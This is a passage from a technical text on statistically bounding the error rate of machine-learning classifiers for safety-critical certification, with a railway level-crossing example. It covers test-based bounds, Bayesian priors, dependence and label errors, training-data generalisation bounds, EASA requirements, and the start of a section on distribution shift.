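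If the true rate were above U, a result this good would occur less than one time in twenty. Statistical software computes U as a quantile of the Beta distribution. When the classifier makes no errors, the sum has only one term and the equation becomes (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) gives the example of no errors in 300 tests, which yields a bound of 0.76% at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, the bound is 1.0%.

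Hoeffding's inequality takes a different route. Write Ĝ for the observed rate k/n, and α for the acceptable chance of a wrong bound, which is 0.05 at 95% confidence. The aim is to limit the probability that the observed rate falls short of the true rate by ε or more. For any positive number s, Markov's inequality gives

P(G − Ĝ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−snε) · E[e^(sn(G − Ĝ))]

Because the tests are independent, the expectation is a product of n factors, one for each test. Hoeffding proved that each factor is at most e^(s²/8) if the loss on every test lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is therefore at most e^(−snε + ns²/8), which is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to α gives the margin to add to the observed rate:

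ε = √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

| Test result | Observed error | Clopper–Pearson bound (95%) | Hoeffding bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 errors in 1,000 | 2.4% | 3.4% | 6.3% |
| 0 errors in 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 0 errors in 29,956 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.7% |

The first row is the level-crossing test. Hoeffding's margin is wide because it has to hold for every error rate, including 50%, where the count varies most from one test to the next. Clopper–Pearson uses the fact that counts vary much less when errors are rare. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful when losses are graded, for example if a missed lorry counts as 1 and a needless stop as 0.05, because Clopper–Pearson handles only counts.

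For the crossing, the bound on missed obstructions matters more than the overall bound, because missing an obstruction is the more dangerous error. Only 50 of the 1,000 test pictures show an obstruction, so only those 50 can be used to estimate how often the classifier misses one. It missed 5 of them, or 10%, and the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on that rate is about 20%.

### How many tests to plan

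At 95% confidence, 2,995 tests without an error support an error rate below 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 support a rate below 1 in 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality with a margin of 0.001 requires about 1.5 million tests. Supporting Pai's system objective of fewer than 2 missed signs in 10,000 approaches would take 14,978 approaches without a miss.

These figures are for a one-sided bound, which is the natural choice when only a high error rate is a problem. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided form, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit. That form needs 3,688 clean tests to support a bound of 1 in 1,000, so an assessor comparing two suppliers should check which form each one used.

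Planning for no errors at all is risky for the supplier. A classifier with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, twice as good as it needs to be, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a mistake. A longer test can allow for a few:

| Errors allowed | Tests needed to support "below 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,290 |
| 5 | about 10,510 |
| 10 | about 16,960 |

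The team has to choose its row before testing starts. Suppose it plans for no errors, sees one, and extends the test to 4,740 inputs. A classifier with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

The 95% describes how often the method works. Among many classifiers with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, about one in twenty would pass the clean test by luck. But a classifier that has passed isn't necessarily 95% likely to be good, because if a supplier submitted only bad classifiers, every one that passed would be bad.

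### Failure rates too small to test

The number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the target error rate, and for the most critical functions it becomes impractical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once. If the system handles ten inputs a second, that rate is about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs.

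Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the most common faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it reduces the failure probability by less.

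Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that receives inputs slowly in service but can be tested quickly. With one input a day in service and a tenth of a second per test, the testing time drops to 1.3 years. A computer can likewise run a classifier on stored images much faster than a camera supplies them, but testing is still slow because somebody has to determine the right answer for each image. At ten seconds per label, 29,956 images take about 83 hours of work, while the 3 billion images needed for a rate of one in a billion would take about 950 years.

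Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same limit through Bayesian statistics. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, an observer who started with no opinion about it would give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without failing. The program therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again, so the observer needs to see a billion hours without failure to claim an even chance of a billion more.

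Both papers concern conventional software, but they treat the program as a black box, so their arguments apply equally to a neural network. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding integrity level but also states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability. Testing alone can support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 inputs, but the assessor needs other evidence for much lower rates.

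### Starting from a partial belief

Littlewood and Strigini's analysis can include that other evidence in the prior, the assessor's belief about the error rate before the test. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible error rate, which is far more than anyone knows. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two statements about the error rate, and calculates the worst conclusion that any prior consistent with them could produce. Zhao and colleagues list the usual statements: the average error rate is no worse than some value, the rate is below some value with a given probability, the system is perfect with a given probability, or it would pass a given number of tests with at least a given probability.

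Suppose an assessor is prepared to state just one thing, that the error rate is at most 1 in 10,000 with probability θ. The requirement is 1 in 1,000, and the classifier passes n tests without an error. In the worst case, all of θ sits at exactly 1 in 10,000, because a better classifier would have been more likely to pass. The remaining probability sits just above 1 in 1,000, where a classifier that breaks the requirement has its best chance of passing. The assessor's confidence that the classifier meets the requirement is then at least

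θ · 0.9999ⁿ / (θ · 0.9999ⁿ + (1 − θ) · 0.999ⁿ)

| Prior probability that the error is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence in "below 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,710 |
| 0.5 | 3,270 |
| 0.8 | 1,731 |
| 0.9 | 830 |

A strong prior cuts the number of tests needed by almost three-quarters from the 2,995 that the Clopper–Pearson bound requires, while a weak prior increases it. Unlike that bound, the result is a probability that this particular classifier meets its requirement.

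The saving depends on whether the evidence justifies the prior. If the assessor claimed 0.9 when the evidence justified 0.5, the 830 clean tests would support 68% confidence rather than 95%. Zhao and colleagues propose deriving the prior from work during development, such as robustness proofs and theoretical bounds on generalisation error. For a classifier, they take "perfect" to mean that the estimation and approximation errors are both zero, so only the Bayes error remains. That is a very strong belief about a network trained on finite data.

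A team's record is another possible source of the prior. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who started with no opinion should give the next attempt a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. A prior of 0.9 would therefore require eight earlier classifiers, all built the same way for similar problems and all known to have error rates below 1 in 10,000, which few teams could show.

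Conservative assumptions can also greatly increase the amount of testing needed. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how many failure-free demands would justify 99% confidence that a program will handle the next 46 correctly. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely, the answer is 4,602. They then kept only three facts from that prior, the probabilities that the failure rate lies below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The answer rose to 46,861. The worst case consistent with those facts puts almost all the belief at a failure rate of roughly 1 in 4,200, which is high enough to put the next 46 demands at risk but low enough that the program had some chance of passing the test. The smaller answer depended on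 detail in the uniform prior that no evidence supported.

One error during the test can reduce the guaranteed confidence in the claim to zero. In the example with θ, the statement "at most 1 in 10,000" allows all of that belief to be in an error rate of exactly zero. A single error would rule that rate out, however many correct answers came before or after. Salako and Muhammad found the same effect and concluded that the assessor also needs evidence that the software is not perfect. Although this requirement sounds odd for ordinary software, it is easy to argue that a classifier working with ambiguous images is imperfect, since it has some Bayes error.

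### Tests that are not independent

The bounds so far assume independent tests, but neighbouring video frames, like the images in Pai's example, tend to fail together.

An effective sample size corrects for this. Suppose the test has n frames in clips of m frames each, and let ρ be the correlation between errors on two frames of the same clip. The variance of the observed error rate is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent frames, so the test is worth about

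n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent frames. Take 30,000 frames from 100 ten-second clips, with no errors. Counted as independent, they would support a rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Correlation within a clip | Effective sample size | Bound after no errors (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | about 7,500 | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | about 970 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | about 200 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% |

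Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the bound four times as high. A test with no errors cannot be used to estimate ρ, because there are no errors to compare. The safe choice is to treat each clip as one test and use the last row. Clips can be related too. If one camera recorded them all on the same afternoon, the independent unit is the day or the site.

Researchers disagree about how much dependence between tests matters when failures are rare. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they believed its effect was negligible, but that this needed further study. Salako and Muhammad cite later work that used a model allowing for correlated tests and found that small departures from independence significantly affected conservative claims. For video, the table supports the view that dependence matters.

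### Using the same test set twice

A test set gives an unbiased result only the first time it is used. Suppose a team trains 20 networks, each with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, and tests them all on the same 2,995 images. Each network has a 5% chance of making no errors. If their errors were unrelated, there would be a 64% chance that at least one network made none, and the team would naturally choose that one. Networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

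When the team fixes its list of candidates in advance, the correction is simple. With 100 candidates, each one has to pass at a level of 0.05/100, which takes 7,598 clean tests instead of 2,995. The increase is modest because the required number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

Estimating the error is harder when a team looks at its results, changes the network and tests again. If the team sees which images the network got wrong, it can fit the next version to those images, and adjusting for the number of attempts no longer corrects the estimate. An assessor can prevent this by keeping the test set and reporting only "pass" or "fail" after each attempt. As long as every answer is "fail", the team learns nothing about particular images, and dividing 0.05 by the number of permitted attempts is enough. Another check is to build a new test set in the same way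 as the old one, as researchers have done for image recognition.

Choosing a threshold also uses up test data. Uddin and colleagues try many thresholds on one set of data, starting with the lowest, and accept the first whose Clopper–Pearson bound is low enough. They argue that this needs no correction because the order of the thresholds is fixed. But fixed-sequence testing, the principle they rely on, requires stopping at the first failure, and their procedure continues until a threshold passes. Each threshold they try adds a chance of accepting a bad one, so their argument doesn't justify the stated confidence. A team can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold on one set of data and calculating the bound on another.

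### Wrong labels

The people who label test data make mistakes. If a share e of the labels in a two-class test is wrong at random, a classifier with a true error rate of G will disagree with the labels at a rate of G(1 − e) + (1 − G)e. If G is 0.1% and e is 0.5%, the measured error rate is 0.6%, and most of the apparent errors are labelling mistakes. More test data with the same rate of wrong labels would not show that the classifier meets a limit of 1 in 1,000.

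In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and paid people to check them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at least 6% were. Vasudevan and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?*, reviewed the remaining supposed mistakes of leading ImageNet classifiers by hand and judged that nearly half were not mistakes.

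Random label errors make a good classifier look worse than it is, which is at least the safer direction to be wrong. Label errors are dangerous when the labellers make the same mistakes as the classifier, because the test then doesn't count those mistakes. Suppose 1,000 pictures show real obstructions, 20 of them very faint in fog. The labellers mark those 20 as clear, and the classifier misses them along with 10 others. The measured miss rate is 10/980, or about 1%, but the true rate is 30/1,000, or 3%. Shared mistakes are especially likely if the labellers started from the classifier's suggestions.

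Many teams recheck only the cases where the classifier and the label disagree. This can remove errors from the count where the label was wrong and the classifier was right, but it never finds cases where both are wrong in the same way, so it can only lower the measured error rate. Teams should also recheck a random sample of the cases where the two agree, ideally with better information, such as a second camera or a maintenance record.

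### Averages that hide rare dangers

An average error rate can hide rare dangers, as with snow at night, even when the bound on that average is valid. If one picture in 10,000 at the crossing shows a child on the track and the classifier misses every one, a test of 2,995 pictures still has a 74% chance of containing no such picture. The classifier could then pass with a correct bound of 1 in 1,000 on its average error rate.

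The remedy is to set an error limit for each dangerous class and test each class separately. To support a claim that the miss rate for a class is below 1%, a team needs 299 pictures of that class with no misses. If obstructions appear in one picture in 1,000, random sampling would require about 299,000 pictures. The team can instead collect obstructions on purpose, estimate the error in each class, and combine the estimates, weighting each class by its share of the operational profile. It then has to argue that the collected obstructions resemble real ones, which would be hard to do with 300 photographs of a lorry that the team parked on the track on a sunny day.

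Each additional bound also adds a chance of being wrong. With ten classes, each with a 95% bound, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 50%. To be 95% confident in all ten together, the team needs 528 clean pictures per class.

### Failures under random perturbation

Since labelled data from real use are scarce, some researchers generate test inputs by altering the ones they have. Levy and Perl base their certification scheme on a method of this kind called RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment). It makes many randomly altered copies of one input, with no change larger than a set size. For each copy, it records the highest score the network gives to any wrong class. If a statistical test indicates that these scores follow a normal distribution, RoMA uses the normal curve to calculate how often a wrong class would score above a chosen threshold. If the test indicates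 that they don't, RoMA first applies a Box–Cox transformation to make the skewed data more nearly normal.

The normal curve lets RoMA estimate failure probabilities that are too small to measure by counting failures. Suppose 1,000 altered copies of a picture give wrong-class scores with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold is five standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated failure probability is about 3 in 10 million. Measuring a probability that small by counting failures would take millions of copies.

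The estimate is reliable only if the curve is right far beyond the data. If one altered copy in 10,000 made the network fail abruptly, the true probability would be about 350 times the estimate. A sample of 1,000 copies would have a 90% chance of containing no such case, and a test for normality could not then detect the problem.

Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of exact results on small collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons. It took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. For random typing errors in text given to language models, the scores often failed the normality test, but the estimates were within about 0.2 percentage points of the true values. These results are good for failure rates of a few per cent, but they can't validate an estimate of one in a billion. Levy and Perl use that rate as the target in their automatic braking example, which is a proof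 of concept rather than a measurement.

If the scores don't become normal, Levy and Perl suggest changing the kind of perturbation until they do, for example by replacing typing errors with substitutions of similar words. The new certificate would cover word substitutions but not the typing errors that users would still make.

gRoMA extends RoMA from single inputs to a whole class. It draws a random sample of inputs from the class, runs RoMA on those that the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average, which requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs for a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence. The method is therefore still subject to the limit that Butler and Finelli described.

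Even a perfect estimate from gRoMA would not be the generalisation error, because the method leaves out inputs that the network already gets wrong. A network that misses 10% of obstructions could receive an excellent score for the other 90%. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture. It is perfectly robust, because no perturbation changes its answer, but it is wrong about every picture that isn't of a dog.

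Their own method is meant to connect the two quantities. It divides the input space into small cells, estimates how often the classifier is wrong about the true class within each cell, and weights each cell by its probability in the operational profile. In principle, the weighted sum is the generalisation error. In their demonstration, the inputs are points in a square, which they divide into a 250 × 250 grid of 62,500 cells. A third dimension would raise the number to more than 15 million, and an image has thousands of dimensions. Most cells also contain no labelled data, so the method takes the classifier's majority answer in such a cell as the truth. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout one of these cells, the method estimates its error there as zero.

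## Bounding the error from the training data

A team that sets aside 30,000 labelled pictures for a test cannot train on them. Statistical learning theory, which studies when learning from examples works, offers a way to use every picture both to train the classifier and to bound its error. It gives an upper limit on the generalisation gap, and adding that limit to the training error gives an upper bound on the error in use. For large neural networks, this bound is usually valid but far too high to support a safety claim.

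### A bound that covers every candidate

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a classifier chosen before looking at the data. Training breaks this condition because it searches for weights that fit the training examples, so the resulting classifier's low error on those examples may be partly luck. The same problem arose on a small scale with the 20 networks tested on the same images, but training in effect chooses among all the networks that the weights could describe.

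The remedy is a bound that holds for all the candidates at once. Suppose there are N of them and n i.i.d. training examples. For any one candidate, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). The union bound states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. The probability that any candidate exceeds its training error by ε is therefore at most N · e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to α and solving for ε gives

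G ≤ Ĝ_train + √((ln N + ln(1/α)) / 2n)

where Ĝ_train is the training error of whichever candidate the training selected.

A network with a million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, takes up 32 million bits. It is one of 2^32,000,000 possible networks, so ln N is about 22.2 million. With a million training examples, the added term is √(22.2/2), or about 3.3. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound carries no information, and researchers call such a bound vacuous.

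This calculation treats all settings of the weights alike. A team can get a tighter bound by using a code that gives some networks short descriptions and others long ones. If no description is the beginning of another, the values of 2^(−length) add up to at most 1, so the team can give each network a share of α equal to its value. This replaces ln N in the formula with b · ln 2, where b is the length in bits of the trained network's description. If that length is 80,000 bits, the added term falls from 3.3 to about 0.17. The team has to fix the code before seeing the data, because after training it could choose a code that describes the trained network in one bit.

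A bound 17 percentage points above the training error is informative, but it is a long way from a safety target. A sharper formula applies if the network makes no training errors at all. It is the Clopper–Pearson equation for a clean test with a smaller α:

(1 − U)ⁿ = α · 2^(−b)

For an 80,000-bit description and a million examples, U is 5.4%. To support an error rate below 1 in 1,000, the description would have to be no longer than about 1,440 bits, or 180 characters of plain text.

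### Measuring how flexible a family is

Counting candidate classifiers is crude, since many settings of the weights produce the same outputs. Two older measures are based on what a family of classifiers can do.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane into two classes have a VC dimension of 3. A line can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no four points can be split in all sixteen. EASA's concept paper gives the resulting limit on the generalisation gap as

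√((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/α)) / n)

where d is the VC dimension. With straight lines and 1,000 examples, this is about 15 percentage points. Textbook versions include further constants, so the real limit is somewhat higher.

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) points out that a neural network's VC dimension is typically at least as large as its number of weights. The VC bound is therefore vacuous unless there are at least as many training examples as weights. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels each. Connecting a first layer of only 72 units to those pixels takes 56,448 weights, more than the 55,000 training images.

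Rademacher complexity measures how well a family can fit noise. It keeps the actual training inputs, replaces their labels with coin flips σᵢ of +1 or −1, and finds the classifier in the family that agrees with them best:

R = E[max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ · h(xᵢ)]

R is close to 0 if no classifier in the family can do much better than chance, and 1 if some classifier can fit every pattern of flips. For two classes, the limit on the gap is roughly R plus a small term that shrinks as n grows. Because R depends on the team's actual inputs, it can be lower than the VC dimension would suggest. For modern networks, though, R turned out to be close to its maximum.

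### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one and left the training settings unchanged. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.65 million weights, still reached 100% accuracy on its training data, but its accuracy on test images was 9.8%, which is no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, and its test accuracy was 86%.

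On ImageNet, a network similarly fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes. The CIFAR-10 networks also fitted images of pure noise.

The generalisation gap was therefore about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones, even though the family of networks, the training method and the photographs were the same. Any bound on the gap that depends only on those three things must be at least 90 points, so it cannot show that the gap with true labels is as small as 14. This rules out bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity or uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's result can change when one example changes, whatever the labels are.

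Zhang and colleagues also tested whether regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage a network from memorising, accounts for the difference. Two such techniques together raised Inception's test accuracy from 86% to 89%, so the network generalised well even without them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) rejects another possible explanation, that training only ever reaches a simple part of the family, because a simple family would have had a high training error on random labels.

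A useful bound must therefore depend on the labels or on the particular network that training produced. The code-length bound does, because a network that has memorised random labels should need a longer description.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") measure how far training has moved the network from a starting guess. The team fixes a probability distribution P over the weights before seeing the data. After training, it describes the result by a second distribution Q, usually a cloud of weights around the trained ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from P, and it replaces ln N in the bound:

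G(Q) ≤ Ĝ(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/α)) / 2n)

Both errors are averages over networks drawn at random from Q. If many nearby settings of the weights work almost equally well, Q can be wide, which usually keeps the divergence low. A network that works only with very precise weights needs a narrow Q and gets a worse bound.

Dziugaite and Roy used this approach to obtain what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples. They sorted the MNIST digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and trained six networks, each with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights, on 55,000 images. They then adjusted Q by gradient descent to minimise the bound.

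For one network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144 and the average training error over Q was 2.8%. The formula above gives a bound of about 24%, and a sharper version of the inequality gives 16.1%. Across the six networks, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, while the measured test errors were between 3.2% and 3.5%. For a network trained on random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound became vacuous, as it should.

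These bounds apply to a network that draws new random weights for every picture. A railway would normally install one fixed network, and the bounds do not directly cover its error. Some methods extend the guarantee to a single network, but they add error terms.

### Compression bounds

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) applied the code-length idea to networks of practical size by compressing them after training. The paper describes its bounds as "far from tight". It estimates that a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would get a sharp bound if it could be compressed to 30 kibibytes, about a tenth of the size achieved. The simple formula supports this estimate, since with ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, a 30-kibibyte network's error bound is 26 percentage points above its 10% training error. That gives a bound of 36%, compared with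 a test error of 30%.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made the networks easier to compress by starting from random weights and letting training move them only along a small number of random directions. Anyone with the random seed can recreate the starting weights and the directions, so the description of a network needs only the distance moved along each direction. The method rounds these distances to a few levels and gives the most common levels the shortest codes.

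| Work | Task | Upper bound on error | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, 2017 | MNIST, two classes | 16.1–22.3% | 50% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | MNIST, ten classes | 11.6% | 90% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 90% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | ImageNet | 93.5% | 99.9% |

Newer bounds are not necessarily lower. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, obtained bounds of 31.5% on MNIST and 73.8% on CIFAR-10. They describe the CIFAR-10 bound as the first non-vacuous one for neural networks to their knowledge, but Lotfi and colleagues had reported one of 58.2% three years earlier. Training for a low bound also made the classifier less accurate. In one MNIST run with a bound of 33.5%, the randomised network misclassified 16.3% of the test digits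 and the fixed network at the centre of Q misclassified 9.6%, compared with about 2% for ordinary networks of that kind.

Some published bounds look much better because they use part of the training data to choose P. Lotfi and colleagues obtained bounds of 1.4% on MNIST and 40.9% on ImageNet this way. But the bound then depends on the remaining examples, which in effect form a test set. Lotfi and colleagues found that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to those examples gave bounds at least as good as earlier results of this type. García-Pérez and colleagues left such bounds out of their study because, on harder tasks, the method amounts to splitting the data into training and test sets as usual and adding more mathematics.

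### Bounds for language models

Compression bounds now extend to language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights. These models learn from about 20 tokens per weight, so at 3 or 4 bits per weight their descriptions are short relative to the data. The bound also uses the fact that a better model's loss varies less from token to token, which is why the bound improves as the models grow.

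In a typical case, the training loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the limit on the gap is about 1.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 14%, as a geometric average. Adding the gap raises the loss to at most 3.8 nats, which guarantees a probability of about 2% on new data. Guessing among 50,000 tokens would give 0.002%, so the bound is far from vacuous.

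The bound limits a language model's loss on predicting tokens, but a company that uses the model to sort messages into "safe" and "dangerous" needs to know how often the sorting is wrong. It also covers only new next tokens after the passages in the training data, so it gives no guarantee for new documents. According to Finzi and colleagues, earlier work obtained bounds for whole documents, but only by compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which severely reduced their performance.

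### Pick-to-Learn

Pick-to-Learn avoids measuring the network's complexity and instead counts how many examples the network needed to learn from. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, describe it as a loop around any training algorithm:

1. Start with any initial classifier and an empty training set.
2. Run the classifier on all the examples outside the training set.
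3. If it gets any of them wrong, move the worst one into the training set, retrain, and return to step 2.
4. Stop when it gets all the remaining examples right.

The remaining examples serve as a kind of test, although the algorithm has looked at them while choosing. The bound corrects for this. If the algorithm picks k of N examples, the bound U is the solution above k/N of

(α/N) · Σ [C(m, k) / C(N, k)] · (1 − U)^(−(N − m)) = 1, summed from m = k to m = N − 1

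For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this gives:

| Examples picked | Upper bound on error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09% |
| 50 | 0.74% |
| 200 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 11.0% |

The guarantee applies to a single fixed classifier and doesn't depend on how many weights it has. The method requires repeated training, which the team can reduce by adding several examples at a time and continuing from the previous network. An extended version can stop while the network still misclassifies some of the remaining examples, and counts those errors together with the picked examples.

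The bound is always higher than the share of examples picked, so low error rates are hard to support. With 10,000 examples, the algorithm must stop after at most two picks to support a claim that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. With a million examples, the limit is about 900 picks, and the resulting classifier would have to classify all the other examples correctly. This may be possible when the classes are easy to separate or the initial classifier has already learned from other data, but it is much less likely for pictures taken in fog.

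### Whether these bounds belong in a safety argument

Paccagnan and colleagues argue that setting aside more data for testing makes the classifier worse, because less is left for training, while setting aside less makes the bound looser. They report that in many of their control problems Pick-to-Learn gave better designs and better guarantees than the usual methods. Their argument against setting data aside is strongest when each example is expensive, as with pictures of real obstructions on a railway.

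Bounding the error from the training data has little benefit when data are plentiful, because a team with a million examples could hold back 10,000 and lose only 1% of its training data. If the classifier made 100 errors on those 10,000, the Clopper–Pearson bound would be 1.2%, whereas the 80,000-bit description adds 17 percentage points to the training error. Dziugaite and Roy similarly report bounds of about 3% from held-out data and 16% to 22% from training data. Compression bounds are also weaker when data are scarce. With 1,000 examples, the network's description would have to be shorter than 80 bits to keep the added term at 17 percentage points. Pick-to-Learn is more promising for small datasets if a few examples are enough to learn the task.

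The other argument for training bounds is that they explain why a classifier works, which a test result cannot do. Lotfi and colleagues found that shuffling the pixels of the images made networks harder to compress and raised the bounds, while first training the networks on a related task had the opposite effect. An assessor who understood why the error was low would have more reason to trust the classifier than one who had only seen it pass a test.

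Researchers dispute whether the bounds provide that understanding. In *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained the same network on pictures of clothing with two different optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights. A widely used complexity measure fell from about 100,000 to about 0.1, while the test error hardly changed. A PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but its values were nearly the same for MNIST, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, although the network's actual error differed greatly. They found one bound that followed the difficulty of the data, but it does not depend on how the network was trained. They also argue that a tight compression bound need not explain generalisation. García-Pérez and colleagues likewise think it very unlikely that PAC-Bayes in its current form will explain why deep learning is so effective.

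Training bounds are also harder to check. An assessor reviewing a test has to confirm that the classifier was frozen, that the test data were fresh and representative, and that the errors were counted correctly. For a compression bound, the assessor also has to confirm that the code was fixed before the training data were seen, and that the certified network is the one the supplier will install, rather than a compressed or randomised version of it. The training examples must be i.i.d. draws from the operational profile, and they seldom are. Teams collect extra pictures of rare obstructions and add altered copies of existing ones to improve the classifier, but the bound then no longer applies to the error in use.

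For these reasons, a held-out test is better as the main evidence for an error rate. A training bound could in principle supply the prior for conservative Bayesian inference, as Zhao, Banks and their colleagues proposed in 2020. But a bound of 11.6% does not support a prior belief that the error is below 1 in 10,000, the kind of belief that reduced the number of tests in the earlier example.

### What EASA asks for

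Under EASA's concept paper, applicants should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds" (Objective LM-04), which means stating a tolerance for the generalisation gap and the probability of exceeding it. They should also verify those bounds with the test data (Objective LM-14).

According to the paper, theoretical bounds for neural networks and other large models are usually too high to be useful unless the applicant has an impractically large training set, though applicants may be able to use sharper bounds in future. Until then, the paper suggests bounds from the testing phase that do not depend on the model's complexity but require a large test set in addition to the training data. An applicant could therefore meet LM-04 with a bound computed on held-out data, such as a Clopper–Pearson or Hoeffding bound.

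This solution makes the two objectives overlap. If the bound comes from the test set, checking it against the same test set can only confirm the arithmetic. An applicant who wants LM-14 to be a real check needs a second set of held-out data, and labelling it adds to the work that training bounds were supposed to save.

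## Checking the error under changed conditions

A test measures a classifier's error under the conditions in which the test data was collected, and those conditions rarely last. For example, a level crossing is dark for more of the day in winter, and hospitals replace their scanners. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used for training or testing and the data the classifier receives in use. How much of the old test result still applies depends on what has changed.

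### Three kinds of shift

Let P(x) be the probability of input x, and P(y|x) the probability that x belongs to class y. The joint probability of x and y is P(x) · P(y|x), which also equals P(y) · P(x|y). Each kind of shift changes one of these factors.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Covariate shift** | P(x), how often each input occurs | P(y\|x) | Winter brings more night pictures |
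| **Label shift** | P(y), how often each class occurs | P(x\|y) | A quarry opens nearby, and lorries of the usual kind stall on the track more often |
| **Concept shift** | P(y\|x), the right answer for an input | Often P(x) | The railway decides that a bicycle beside the rails now counts as an obstruction |

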